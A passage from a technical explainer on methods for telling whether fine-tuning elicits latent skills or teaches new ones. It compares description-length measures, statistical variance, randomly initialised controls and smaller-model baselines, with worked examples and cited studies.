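A low EDL is evidence of latent skill only if performance also improves a lot. A control that learns nothing would need 4 bits for each of the five examples and still need 4 bits for each new one, so its EDL would be 20 − 20 = 0, lower than the target's. So if only the target improves, the control's EDL adds little information beyond the scores.

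The evaluator can then look at how the target's EDL changes with dataset size. For an elicited skill, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall as the dataset grows, because later examples repeat what the first ones made clear. For a taught skill, it may rise before it falls. In their toy model of teaching, a task has K equally common concepts, and the model must see each one at least once. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 × K examples, so if protocols contained 100 kinds of error, the peak would come at around 179 examples. Learning the answer format can distort the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the bits in the answer itself.

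*Bits That Count*, the companion paper presented at the 2026 ICML conference, tested these ideas experimentally and found that a few bits were enough for elicitation in many cases. In a preview of the results, Donoway and colleagues report that EDL per token fell steadily for elicited skills and rose at first for taught ones. This held for Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should if it measures learnable structure.

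The two kinds of skill also differed in how many trained parameters they needed. Low-rank adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicited skills, and at more than 1 bit for taught ones. Donoway and colleagues present these thresholds as observations that theory does not yet explain. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly reports that training a few thousand to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

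To compare the EDL of two models, the evaluator needs a training algorithm that suits both, because a learning rate too low for the control would raise its code length even if it had the same latent skill as the target. Both models should see the examples in the same order, or the evaluator should average over several orders. The test must resemble the training data. The evaluator also needs the probabilities that each model gives to the answers, which developers of closed models may not provide. Models also divide text into different fragments, called tokens, and according to *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, this distorts comparisons of prediction quality per token. Counting bits per answer or per character avoids most of the problem.

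Even then, EDL measures only how much a model's predictions improve. A model can absorb bits by learning biology or by learning to look for odd temperatures. Donoway and colleagues developed the measure for supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet apply to reinforcement learning.

### Chance variation

A gap combines four scores, each with its own sampling error. If the test has n questions and the four errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is

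√[(S₀(1 − S₀) + S₁(1 − S₁) + C₀(1 − C₀) + C₁(1 − C₁)) / n]

With scores of 40%, 80%, 10% and 40% on a 100-question test, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −7 to 27. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side would take about 1,100 questions. The models usually answer the same questions, so the evaluator can instead calculate the gap for each question and measure how much it varies. This usually gives a narrower interval, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

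Two gains can each be clearly above zero even when the difference between them is not. *Learning by Doing* (2026) gave models written instructions without fine-tuning and tested each model four times on each of 97 banking tasks. At maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 8.5 points (95% interval 2.3 to 15.0) and GPT-6 Luna gained 5.2 (0.5 to 9.8). If the errors are treated as independent, the difference of 3.3 points has an interval from roughly −5 to 11, which includes zero. All eight of the paper's comparisons had intervals above zero, but only four stayed significant after a correction for making eight comparisons. An evaluator who tries several controls and reports the largest gap needs a similar correction.

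Even ranking two models is hard with a small test. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) estimated the smallest difference in ability that small samples of a benchmark can reliably detect. For randomly chosen questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that difference was about 6 points with 50 questions and 4.4 points with 100. Measuring a gap between gains involves twice as many scores, so it needs a larger test.

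Adding test questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. Each run depends on a random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples and an adapter's starting values. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds. Sampling error on its 1,000-question test was 3.4 points either way, but the variation between runs was about twice as large. If a target and a control each vary by 7 points either way, the gap between them varies by about 10 points either way from this cause alone. Training each model with four seeds and averaging the results would halve that variation.

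But averages can mislead when a skill appears in some runs and not in others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset the final layers of each to random values, and trained each one on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the runs split into two groups. One scored close to 0% because the models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With more than 20% MMLU, every run scored around 25% or better, as did every run of a model three times as large with 10% MMLU.

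If an evaluator used the larger model as the target and the smaller one as the control, with the 10% mixture, the size of the gap could therefore depend heavily on the control's seed. Zhao and colleagues found similar splits in models trained from scratch. Some models that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits could also add 40-digit numbers, while others mostly failed. In a grammar task, most six-layer models applied the correct English rule every time, but some never did. The splits also appeared in the models' prediction losses, so measuring bits instead of right answers does not remove the problem. Resetting whole layers adds more randomness than ordinary fine-tuning does, so splits may be less common in a typical evaluation.

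Using the same seed for the target and the control does not pair their runs either. Zhao and colleagues note that when two models differ in size, the starting weights they get from the same seed are not meaningfully related. The evaluator needs several runs of each model, and the number depends on how often the control succeeds. If the control learns the skill in 30% of runs, a single run will fail to show the skill 70% of the time, and five runs will all fail to show it about 17% of the time.

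When runs split this way into successes and failures, the share that succeed and the typical score of those that do are more informative than the average, which may not match any actual run. One successful run is enough to show that the data can teach the skill to a model like the control, provided the control really lacked it. But the best of many runs will have scored well partly by luck, so the evaluator should retest that model on new questions.

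## Randomly initialised models as the baseline

A randomly initialised model is useful as a control mainly because it starts with no knowledge of biology or even English, so it can't already have the skill. A smaller or older model may have learned some protocol debugging from its pretraining text.

Keeping the architecture the same also matters, because some architectures suit a task better than others even before training. For example, a network that compares neighbouring points in a signal will pick out rhythms more easily than one that doesn't, even if its weights are random. If the pretrained and randomly initialised networks share an architecture, both have this advantage, so a difference in their results comes from the starting weights, as long as the training suits both.

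### Training the whole network or only a classifier

Researchers run this comparison in two ways. In whole-network training, every weight can change. The gap between the pretrained and randomly initialised models then includes everything pretraining contributed, including knowledge, skills and how easily the network trains. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, on four datasets and trained the same network on them from random weights. The randomly initialised network needed more steps, and its final error on the training examples tended to be higher even after extra passes over the data. So part of a gap can exist because training is easier from pretrained weights, even if the pretrained model had none of the tested skill.

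The other version freezes the randomly initialised network's weights. Researchers run each input through the network, record the numbers its internal layers produce (its features), and train only a small classifier on them. They do the same with the pretrained network. The difference in the classifiers' performance shows whether pretraining made the answer easier to read from the features. It doesn't show how well either network would do after fine-tuning, because both networks' weights stay fixed.

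Frozen random features are often useful for classification. Each unit in a random network computes an arbitrary mixture of its inputs. Among thousands of such mixtures, some will happen to differ between, say, a seizure and normal brain activity, and the classifier learns which ones to use.

An evaluator who fine-tunes the target with low-rank adapters has to decide whether to train the randomly initialised control the same way or to train all of its weights. Using the same adapters leaves nearly all of the control's weights random, which is close to freezing the network. Training all of the weights gives the control a better chance to learn, but then the two models no longer receive the same training.

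The frozen version grew out of late-2010s research on what the features of language models contain. Researchers trained small classifiers, known as probes, to predict properties such as whether a word was a noun or a verb from those features. A probe that did well might have found the information in the features or learned the task itself. Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on frozen random networks, and the probes did strikingly well on grammatical tasks until the researchers reduced their training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the pretrained network and randomised the task instead. In their "control tasks", every word has an arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. They subtracted control-task accuracy from real-task accuracy to see how much of a probe's success went beyond memorisation.

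### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used whole-network training to express the value of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, and others had first trained on ordinary text, from a collection of 24 billion characters. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much more Python a random model of the same size would have needed to predict Python equally well. They named this extra amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and found that it followed a simple formula when fine-tuning data was scarce:

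D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of model parameters, excluding those that represent vocabulary and word position. For models pretrained on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

- 300,000^0.18 ≈ 9.7
- 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 774
- D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

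Pretraining therefore had the same effect as adding about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. The formula is only approximate, and Hernandez and colleagues estimated a ratio of about 1,000 for the same case from their measured curves.

The ratio falls as the dataset grows. Ten times as much Python multiplies D_T by only 10^0.18, or about 1.5, so the ratio drops from 475 to about 72. A model ten times larger gets about 2.4 times as much effective data from pretraining.

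Measuring a gap in units of data avoids the choice between percentage points and odds, but the evaluator needs much more data than the target uses. If the ratio for protocol debugging were also 475, someone with 500 demonstrations would need another 237,500 to find out when a randomly initialised control catches up. Hernandez and colleagues could do this because they had 22 billion characters of public Python.

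They also pretrained some models on an equal mixture of text and code in other programming languages. For these, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096, which gives about 546 million characters in the same example, or roughly 1,800 times the fine-tuning data. A model trained on a lot of Java and C presumably learns much more about programming than one trained mostly on English. Yet by these figures the text-only model had a 475-fold advantage over a random network, and adding code in other languages multiplied that by less than four. An evaluator who saw only a large advantage over a random control would have trouble telling which of the two models had learned to program.

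The pretraining text may have contained some Python, so the pretrained models' advantage could partly reflect practice at the task. Before fine-tuning, the larger text-trained models predicted Python about as well as randomly initialised models would have after training on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. To test whether hidden Python could explain this, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pretraining data. If the text had already contained the same amount, the effective data should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, so they conclude that most of the benefit came from text that wasn't Python.

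These results have several limits. The researchers used training settings designed for learning natural language from scratch, and on small datasets training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned initial rise. They also studied only how well models predict Python. They say it is unclear how far the findings would apply to supervised training or reinforcement learning, the methods evaluators use.

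### When pretraining gets in the way

Pretraining could hurt performance when there was plenty of fine-tuning data. Models with 1 million parameters predicted Python better when trained from random weights than when pretrained, once they had more than about 100 million characters of fine-tuning data. Some small pretrained models could not catch up with models trained from random weights, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have brought them within 1% of their best possible performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and compare pretraining in these cases to bad starting weights that the model struggles to recover from. They didn't try to fix it with better training settings, and they say large models might behave differently.

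A follow-up, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), tested whether repetition in the pretraining data could cause ossification. It could, but the effect was large only when repetition was extreme, with repeated text making up 90% of training. The fine-tuned model then performed like one about 1.6 times smaller. The paper calls this "medium causal evidence" that repetition explains ossification.

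Because of ossification, a randomly initialised control can gain more than the target even if the target had some latent skill. When this happens on a very large dataset, it may only show that the target's old weights slowed its learning.

### What later work added

The 2021 formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, included one by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 15 points in its pretraining on five datasets, for a total of 750 training runs. Barnett used a formula from earlier research on images:

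loss = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

Here the loss is the model's prediction error, p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. A, G, α and β are constants fitted to each dataset, and the exponents differ from those in the 2021 formula. G is the part of the error that would still be left for fine-tuning to reduce after unlimited pretraining. Barnett calls G the transfer gap, although it describes a dataset, not the difference between two models' gains.

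G was 2.57 for an encyclopedia of invented biographies and 0.17 for recent mathematics papers. This makes sense because a model can learn invented facts only from the dataset that contains them, while much of what helps predict a mathematics paper appears in older ones. But G was also fairly low, at 0.55, for a house cat's genome. Barnett attributes this to how little a model could learn from the sequence, so a low G doesn't by itself show that pretraining supplied the skill.

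Other research suggests that the advantage over a random network depends on how a model is pretrained. In image tasks, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pretraining data affected final performance most, followed by model size, while the effect of fine-tuning data was comparatively modest. Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, pretrained more than 120 models on recordings of heartbeats. Those that learned from the recordings alone transferred better to unfamiliar clinical tasks than those that learned from doctors' diagnoses.

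The advantage can also last beyond small datasets. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) studied models that predict the energy of groups of atoms and the forces between them. A pretrained model with 1,000 examples did better than a randomly initialised one with more than 10,000, and it was still ahead with all 240,000. By extending the trends in a straight line, the paper estimates that the randomly initialised model would catch up after about 720,000 examples for energy and 317,000 for forces.

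### Time series and brain recordings

Two 2026 studies tested foundation models (pretrained models meant for many tasks) against random controls and found that pretraining often contributed little.

In *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models*, Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim (2026) studied seven pretrained models that classify sequences of measurements, such as hand movements or heartbeats. They compared each model with five randomly initialised copies of the same network. They froze all the networks, trained four kinds of classifier on the features, and averaged the results. Testing each model on 26 or 27 datasets gave 183 comparisons.

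The pretrained versions averaged 68.9% accuracy and the random ones 66.4%, a difference of 2.58 points before rounding. The pretrained version scored higher in 127 comparisons, lower in 53 and the same in 3. Its average advantage ranged from 1.43 to 5.19 points by model, and after a correction for testing seven models, only the largest, NuTime's, was statistically significant. Some differences on individual tasks were much larger, in both directions. MOMENT-Small scored 74% with pretrained weights and 53% with random ones on recordings of worms' movements, but 27% with pretrained weights and 49% with random ones on a task about the direction of hand movements.

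ROCKET, an older method that uses random filters and no pretraining, averaged 75.4% accuracy on the 24 datasets that every method could handle. The best foundation model averaged 73.1%. Someone who looked only at the foundation models' scores might have credited pretraining with accuracy that random features can also provide. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim warn against extending their results to full fine-tuning, which might use information that a classifier can't extract from frozen features.

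Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, ran both versions of the experiment. EEG (electroencephalography) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They tested five public models and one of their own, and gave each a "random twin" with the same architecture. In the frozen version, the twins did as well as the pretrained models or better in many cases:

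| Task | Models whose random twin matched or beat them |
|---|---|
| Recognising sleep stages | 3 of 6 |
| Recognising emotions | 3 of 6 |
| Telling which movement a person imagines | 2 of 5 |
| Detecting the brain's response to a significant stimulus | 1 of 6 |

There were exceptions, such as CBraMod, which scored 0.596 on sleep stages against 0.461 for its randomly initialised twin. When Jeon and colleagues drew the random weights twice for the same model and task, the scores differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. With a single random control, a small advantage could therefore appear or disappear depending on the draw, even before counting the variation between training runs.

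Their own model shows why the baseline has to have the same architecture. On one test of imagined movement, an early layer of the pretrained network scored 0.708, well above its output layer. The same layer in a randomly initialised copy scored 0.702, so the architecture accounts for nearly all of a score that might otherwise have been credited to pretraining.

In the whole-network version, Jeon and colleagues trained the randomly initialised counterparts with a learning rate ten times that of the pretrained models. They argue that a shared rate would have undertrained the counterparts and exaggerated the benefit of pretraining. Pretraining helped on average in 23 of 30 pairs of model and dataset. But the benefit was more than twice the spread between runs in only 5 pairs, and in one pair pretraining hurt by more than that.

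The loss came from a model called LUNA on a test for Alzheimer's disease. LUNA scored 0.290 lower than its randomly initialised twin, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three further experiments with equal learning rates still gave losses of 0.124 to 0.287, so the different rates don't explain it. In the frozen version, LUNA's pretrained features were at least as good as the random ones. The frozen and fine-tuned versions can therefore give different results for the same model on the same data, so an evaluator interested in fine-tuning can't rely on the frozen one.

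Other EEG studies disagree about how much pretraining helps. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 foundation models and 57 tasks, and found that pretraining improved final performance compared with training the same architectures from scratch. The benefit grew with the amount of labelled data, whereas in the Python experiments pretraining mattered most when data was scarce. One possible reason is that with very few labelled recordings, the pretrained and from-scratch models both do too poorly for a difference to show. Jeon and colleagues found no general advantage for pretrained features when they cut the labels to 10%, but they used a single fine-tuning recipe and five-second recordings, which may not suit every model.

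A pretrained model can beat its randomly initialised version on one task and lose to it on another. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) compared frozen pretrained and random versions of a model named REVE. The random version was better at distinguishing normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia (0.667 against 0.570), while the pretrained version was better at detecting seizures (0.793 against 0.691).

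### Why the control says little about language tasks

A random network can do well on brain recordings because the task requires only a label and the signal itself contains useful patterns. Learning to write solutions would take far more text than the protocol demonstrations provide. If each of the 500 demonstrations is 2,000 characters long, the dataset has 1 million characters, while Hernandez and colleagues' pretraining text had 24,000 times as many. From so little text, a random network might learn which letters are common and repeat a few frequent phrases, but it wouldn't learn to read a protocol, so it would score about zero before and after training.

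The gap would then equal the target's whole gain, whatever the target knew beforehand:

| The target before fine-tuning | Target's gain | Random control's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could debug protocols but refused to | 50 points | 0 | 50 points |
| Knew the biology but not how to look for errors | 50 points | 0 | 50 points |
| Could read English but knew little biology | 50 points | 0 | 50 points |

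The demonstrations taught almost nothing in the first case and a great deal in the last, but the scores are identical. The gap is useless here as an upper limit on the elicited gain, since it is no lower than the target's total gain. The result shows that pretraining mattered, but not that it supplied the tested skill.

A pretrained model can also far outperform a randomly initialised one on a task that is new to it. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), a model pretrained on several annotation tasks learned a shape-matching task unlike those it had trained on. It reached 69.5% accuracy after 1,000 training steps and 77.7% after 5,000, while the same network starting from random weights scored 0% however long it trained. The paper concludes that pretraining gave the model general tendencies that helped it learn. This is a more natural explanation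 than a latent ability to match those shapes, so even a gap this large may not mean that the model already had the ability.

The randomly initialised control fails because it lacks the prerequisites for the task, an extreme case of a problem that weaker models can have. More training on the same 500 examples won't fix this. With enough of the right data, a random network could learn the language too, but the evaluator would then in effect be pretraining it.

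### Where a random control helps

Random controls are most informative when the dataset is large enough, or the task simple enough, for a network to learn the task from scratch. Classifying images and signals often qualifies. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, Graemer and Di Caprio (2026) trained two kinds of network to identify cell types in a large collection of microscope images, using a longer training schedule for the randomly initialised versions. One network reached 88.0% accuracy from random weights and 91.4% from pretrained ones, and the other reached 87.8% and 90.5%. It is reasonable to say that the networks can learn most of the skill from the data and that pretraining adds about 3 points. Artificial tasks with few symbols, such as adding long numbers, can also work, since small models can learn them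 from scratch.

A random control that succeeds is also useful on language tasks, because prior knowledge can't explain its score. If the protocol test were multiple choice, a random network trained on the 500 demonstrations might score well above guessing on new questions. It would then have to be using a shortcut, such as the length of the faulty steps, and the target's gain would be suspect too. Training even a large network on 500 examples takes very little compute compared with pretraining it.

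When the control fails, the evaluator can train it on increasing fractions of the data and see whether its score rises. A steady rise allows a rough estimate, like the one for the models of atoms, of how much more data the control would need to match the target. If the score stays at chance, there is nothing to extrapolate, and the evaluator needs a control that can at least read the demonstrations.

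Outside evaluators often can't use this control. Building it requires the target's exact architecture, which developers of closed models may keep secret. Fine-tuning services also don't normally let customers start from random weights.

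## Smaller models as the baseline

Unlike a randomly initialised network, a smaller model from the target's own family can read the demonstrations. Developers often release a model in several sizes, such as the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct. The versions usually share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so each demonstration becomes the same sequence of tokens for both models, and an evaluator can directly compare how many bits each one absorbs. The versions are also pretrained on similar text. If the control came from another family, a gap might only mean that the control's developer had collected fewer biology papers.

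### What changes with size

A smaller model lacks more than the skill in question, and its other deficits can widen the gap. It has less capacity for storage and for computation per token, and it knows fewer facts. Suppose the planted error in a protocol is that the third step heats an enzyme before it is used. A model that knows heat destroys most enzymes can easily follow the demonstration, but a model that doesn't know this may learn only that the third step was wrong.

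Smaller models may also have trouble with long examples and long answers. *When2Think* (2026) found that reasoning models with 7 billion parameters used more tokens than those with 32 billion and still got fewer answers right. If a test cuts answers off at a fixed length, the control could lose points because it ran out of room. *When2Think* reports a similar trend in DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of models trained on a larger model's reasoning. But *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested that family on arithmetic and algorithmic problems and found no systematic improvement in efficiency with size. An evaluator can check for this problem by counting how many of each model's answers reach the length limit.

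### The 29-trace experiment

Reasoning models write out long working, called a trace, before they answer. Researchers have found that training an ordinary model on a small number of traces can greatly improve it. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes s1-32B, which became a strong reasoning model after training on 1,000 examples, and argues that if so few are enough, the ability to reason must already be latent in the pretrained weights.

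This argument assumes that 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model to reason, which can't be checked without a control. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, provides one by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on as few as 29 traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The largest model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the two smaller ones gained little or got worse. The paper concludes that general reasoning ability may already be partly latent in larger models.

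Training lowered the smaller models' validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, in this case other reasoning traces. The models got better at predicting traces without getting better at solving problems. The lower loss rules out the simplest explanation for their failure, that the training had no effect on them.

But the same amount of learning can produce very different changes in test scores. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. Training cuts both models' mistakes by a fifth:

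| | Mistakes per step | Problems solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, before | 5% | 0.6% | |
| Small model, after | 4% | 1.7% | 1 point |
| Large model, before | 1% | 37% | |
| Large model, after | 0.8% | 45% | 8 points |

In this invented case, the large model gains 7 more points even though both models improve by the same proportion. The gap comes from the large model's greater reliability before training, which isn't the same as a hidden ability to reason. A fairer comparison would include problems short enough for the small model to finish.

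The number of traces matters too. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) found that small models trained on traces of programming problems go through an early phase in which they don't reason usefully. Twenty-nine traces may be too few to get a small model past that phase. The same paper found that easier problems helped small models more at this stage, but developers often choose hard ones. Ye and colleagues, for instance, discarded every problem that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. The small models' failure shows that these 29 traces didn't teach them to reason, but more traces, or traces of easier problems, might have.

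### Whether a rank-1 adapter answers the capacity objection

Full fine-tuning changes about 20 times as many numbers in a 32-billion-parameter model as in a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the large model might simply have had more room to learn. To test this, *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* also trained the large model with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest standard form of LoRA. For a weight matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 25 million numbers. A rank-1 adapter instead trains two lists of 5,000 numbers, one for the rows and one for the columns, and adds their product to the matrix. The large model still improved substantially, even though the adapter had only 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the full model.

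Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, give scores for a similar adapter on the same 32-billion-parameter model. They trained it on 1,000 R1 traces instead of 29, and compared it with full fine-tuning:

| Test | Before | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
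| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapter recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 10-point difference there amounts to three problems.

These results are good evidence that the large model didn't need billions of adjustable weights to improve. An adapter of this size has about 10 million parameters (0.03% of 32 billion), and full fine-tuning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model changes about 150 times as many.

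However, the adapter limits only how much training can change the model. The other 32 billion weights still take part in every calculation, so the large model keeps its advantage in computing power and knowledge. It could have learned a new method from the traces and carried it out using capabilities that the small model lacks.

The adapter's ten million parameters could also store much of what the 29 traces say, so its success doesn't prove that the large model already knew it. Ward and colleagues' 1,000 traces contained roughly 10 million tokens. If the 29 traces were about as long on average, they contained about 290,000 tokens, and the adapter had more than 30 parameters for each one.

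Small models may need larger adapters than big ones. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) trained small models on mathematics with RL on a low budget. Adapters of rank 8 failed. With rank 256, the general-purpose models improved significantly, but some specialised models, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got much worse. If a small control model fails to improve with a small adapter, an evaluator should try a larger one, or full fine-tuning, before concluding that the model can't learn from the data.

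### When the smaller model has the skill too

Much smaller updates are possible with RL. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a version of LoRA that can train as few as one parameter. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems, and compared the results with full fine-tuning scores from an earlier study. The average scores on six mathematics tests were:

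| Parameters trained | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 40.3% |
| 16 (3-billion model) or 13 (7-billion model) | 37.1% | 50.1% |
| 252 or 196 | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| All | 48.0% | 55.2% |

With full fine-tuning, the smaller model gained 15.3 points and the larger one 14.9. Most of both gains probably came from what the models could already do. Training only 252 parameters gave the smaller model 80% of its improvement, and those parameters fit in about a kilobyte, which can't hold much mathematics. Using the smaller model as a control for the larger one would be misleading here, because the near-zero gap between their gains would suggest that the training taught both models the skill.

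The control was weaker than the target but had much of the same latent skill, perhaps because the two had similar pretraining data. Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama models on GSM8K. They suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, a smaller Qwen model was probably trained on them too, and using it as a control would make an elicited gain look taught.

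The two models gained almost the same amount from full fine-tuning, but the larger one was easier to improve with very small updates. Training 13 parameters gave it about two thirds of its full gain, while training 16 gave the smaller model less than a third of its full gain.

This check is less useful for demonstrations. Morris and colleagues report that SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than RL did to reach the same performance. On GSM8K, training 13 parameters of the 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 76% to 91% with RL but only to 83% with SFT. They suspect that SFT makes the model absorb every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not, whereas a reward indicates what matters. If so, a model might need a fairly large adapter to learn from demonstrations even when the skill is latent.

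### How fine-tuning moves the point where a skill appears

A model that scores at chance before fine-tuning may still improve a lot with it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied skills that seem to appear suddenly as models improve. They used OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including checkpoints from partway through pretraining. They tested each one on tasks including GSM8K and MMLU with a few solved examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned it and tested it again.

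They described the scores with a line that stays flat and then bends upwards:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, which falls as the model improves. B is the score of a model without the skill, and A is how steeply the score rises. E, the point of emergence, is the loss at which the score begins to rise. Fine-tuning raised E, so the skill appeared in weaker models than before.

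The table below uses invented values. A is 100 points per unit of loss, B is 25%, and fine-tuning raises E from 1.8 to 2.1.

| Pretraining loss | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 25% | 25% | 0 points |
| 2.0 | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| 1.85 | 25% | 50% | 25 points |
| 1.7 | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| 1.6 | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

The first three models all start at 25%, the level of guessing, but they gain 0, 10 and 25 points. If the target is the model with a loss of 1.7, the gap between its gain and the control's could be 30, 20 or 5 points, depending on which of the three the evaluator chose as the control, and their starting scores don't help with that choice. The last two models gain equally because both had already passed the point of emergence.

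Snell and colleagues observed large changes of this kind. Before fine-tuning, their 3-billion-parameter checkpoints all scored at or near chance on the study's four tasks. On some tasks, full fine-tuning took even a checkpoint that had seen only 42 billion of its eventual 1 trillion pretraining tokens well past the point of emergence. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), SFT raised all of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's scores on an instruction-following test, while the 7-billion-parameter version, which started much higher, improved on some scores and fell on others.

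The amount of fine-tuning data determines how far the point moves. Snell and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on random fractions of each dataset, and found that more data moved E further towards weaker models. They fitted the formula

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the amount of fine-tuning data and k, α and C are constants for each task. By extending the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they could estimate when a model would show the skill without fine-tuning. On MMLU and GSM8K, this worked using only models trained with about a quarter of the computing power of the first model to show it. On the other two tasks, they needed models with about half.

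An evaluator who compares a target and a control at only one dataset size could therefore get a result that would reverse at another size. With 29 examples, the large model may be above the point of emergence and the small one below it, while with thousands, both may be above it.

In these experiments, models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, both before and after fine-tuning. This is stronger evidence against the capacity objection than the rank-1 run, because the whole network varied in size, not just the trained part. But the largest model had only about four times as many parameters as the smallest, and none of the tasks required traces of thousands of tokens.

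Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning elicits latent abilities or teaches new ones, speeding up a change that further pretraining would have caused. On MMLU, rank-1 adapters moved the point of emergence about as far as full fine-tuning did, which suggests that the models needed only a small change. Yet that point hardly moved with a different number of examples in the prompt or with prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial sequence placed before the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

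### Reading a series of sizes

A series of models can show where between the control and the target the gain appears. These two invented results for the protocol example have the same gap of 43 points between the smallest and largest models:

| Parameters | Gain, smooth series | Gain, series with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 7 points | 7 points |
| 3 billion | 17 points | 8 points |
| 7 billion | 29 points | 7 points |
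| 14 billion | 38 points | 47 points |
| 32 billion (target) | 50 points | 50 points |

In the smooth series, the target differs from its smaller relatives only in how much it gains from the data. Gradual growth in knowledge or capacity could explain this without any latent skill in protocol debugging. Larger models also gained steadily more from pretraining in Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiments. A latent skill that strengthens with size would also produce a smooth curve, but the curve is still a reason not to treat the full 43 points as elicited.

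In the other series, results jump between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two largest models may have a latent skill that the smaller ones lack, or a prerequisite such as knowledge of the relevant biology. The evaluator can test both middle models on biology questions and long documents to see what else changes between them. The jump could also come from a test that gives no credit for partial progress, or from an unlucky training run.

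Published series have produced both patterns. The 29-trace experiment found a jump somewhere between 7 and 32 billion parameters, but it tested only three sizes, too few to show how sharp the jump was. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) found a smooth trend in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. These models were trained on worked reasoning and then answered without writing any out. Their answers were less accurate than the original models' answers with written reasoning, but on four mathematics tests the difference shrank steadily as the models got larger. The paper attributes this to stronger latent reasoning in larger models, but a larger model can also do more of a calculation internally before it writes the next token.

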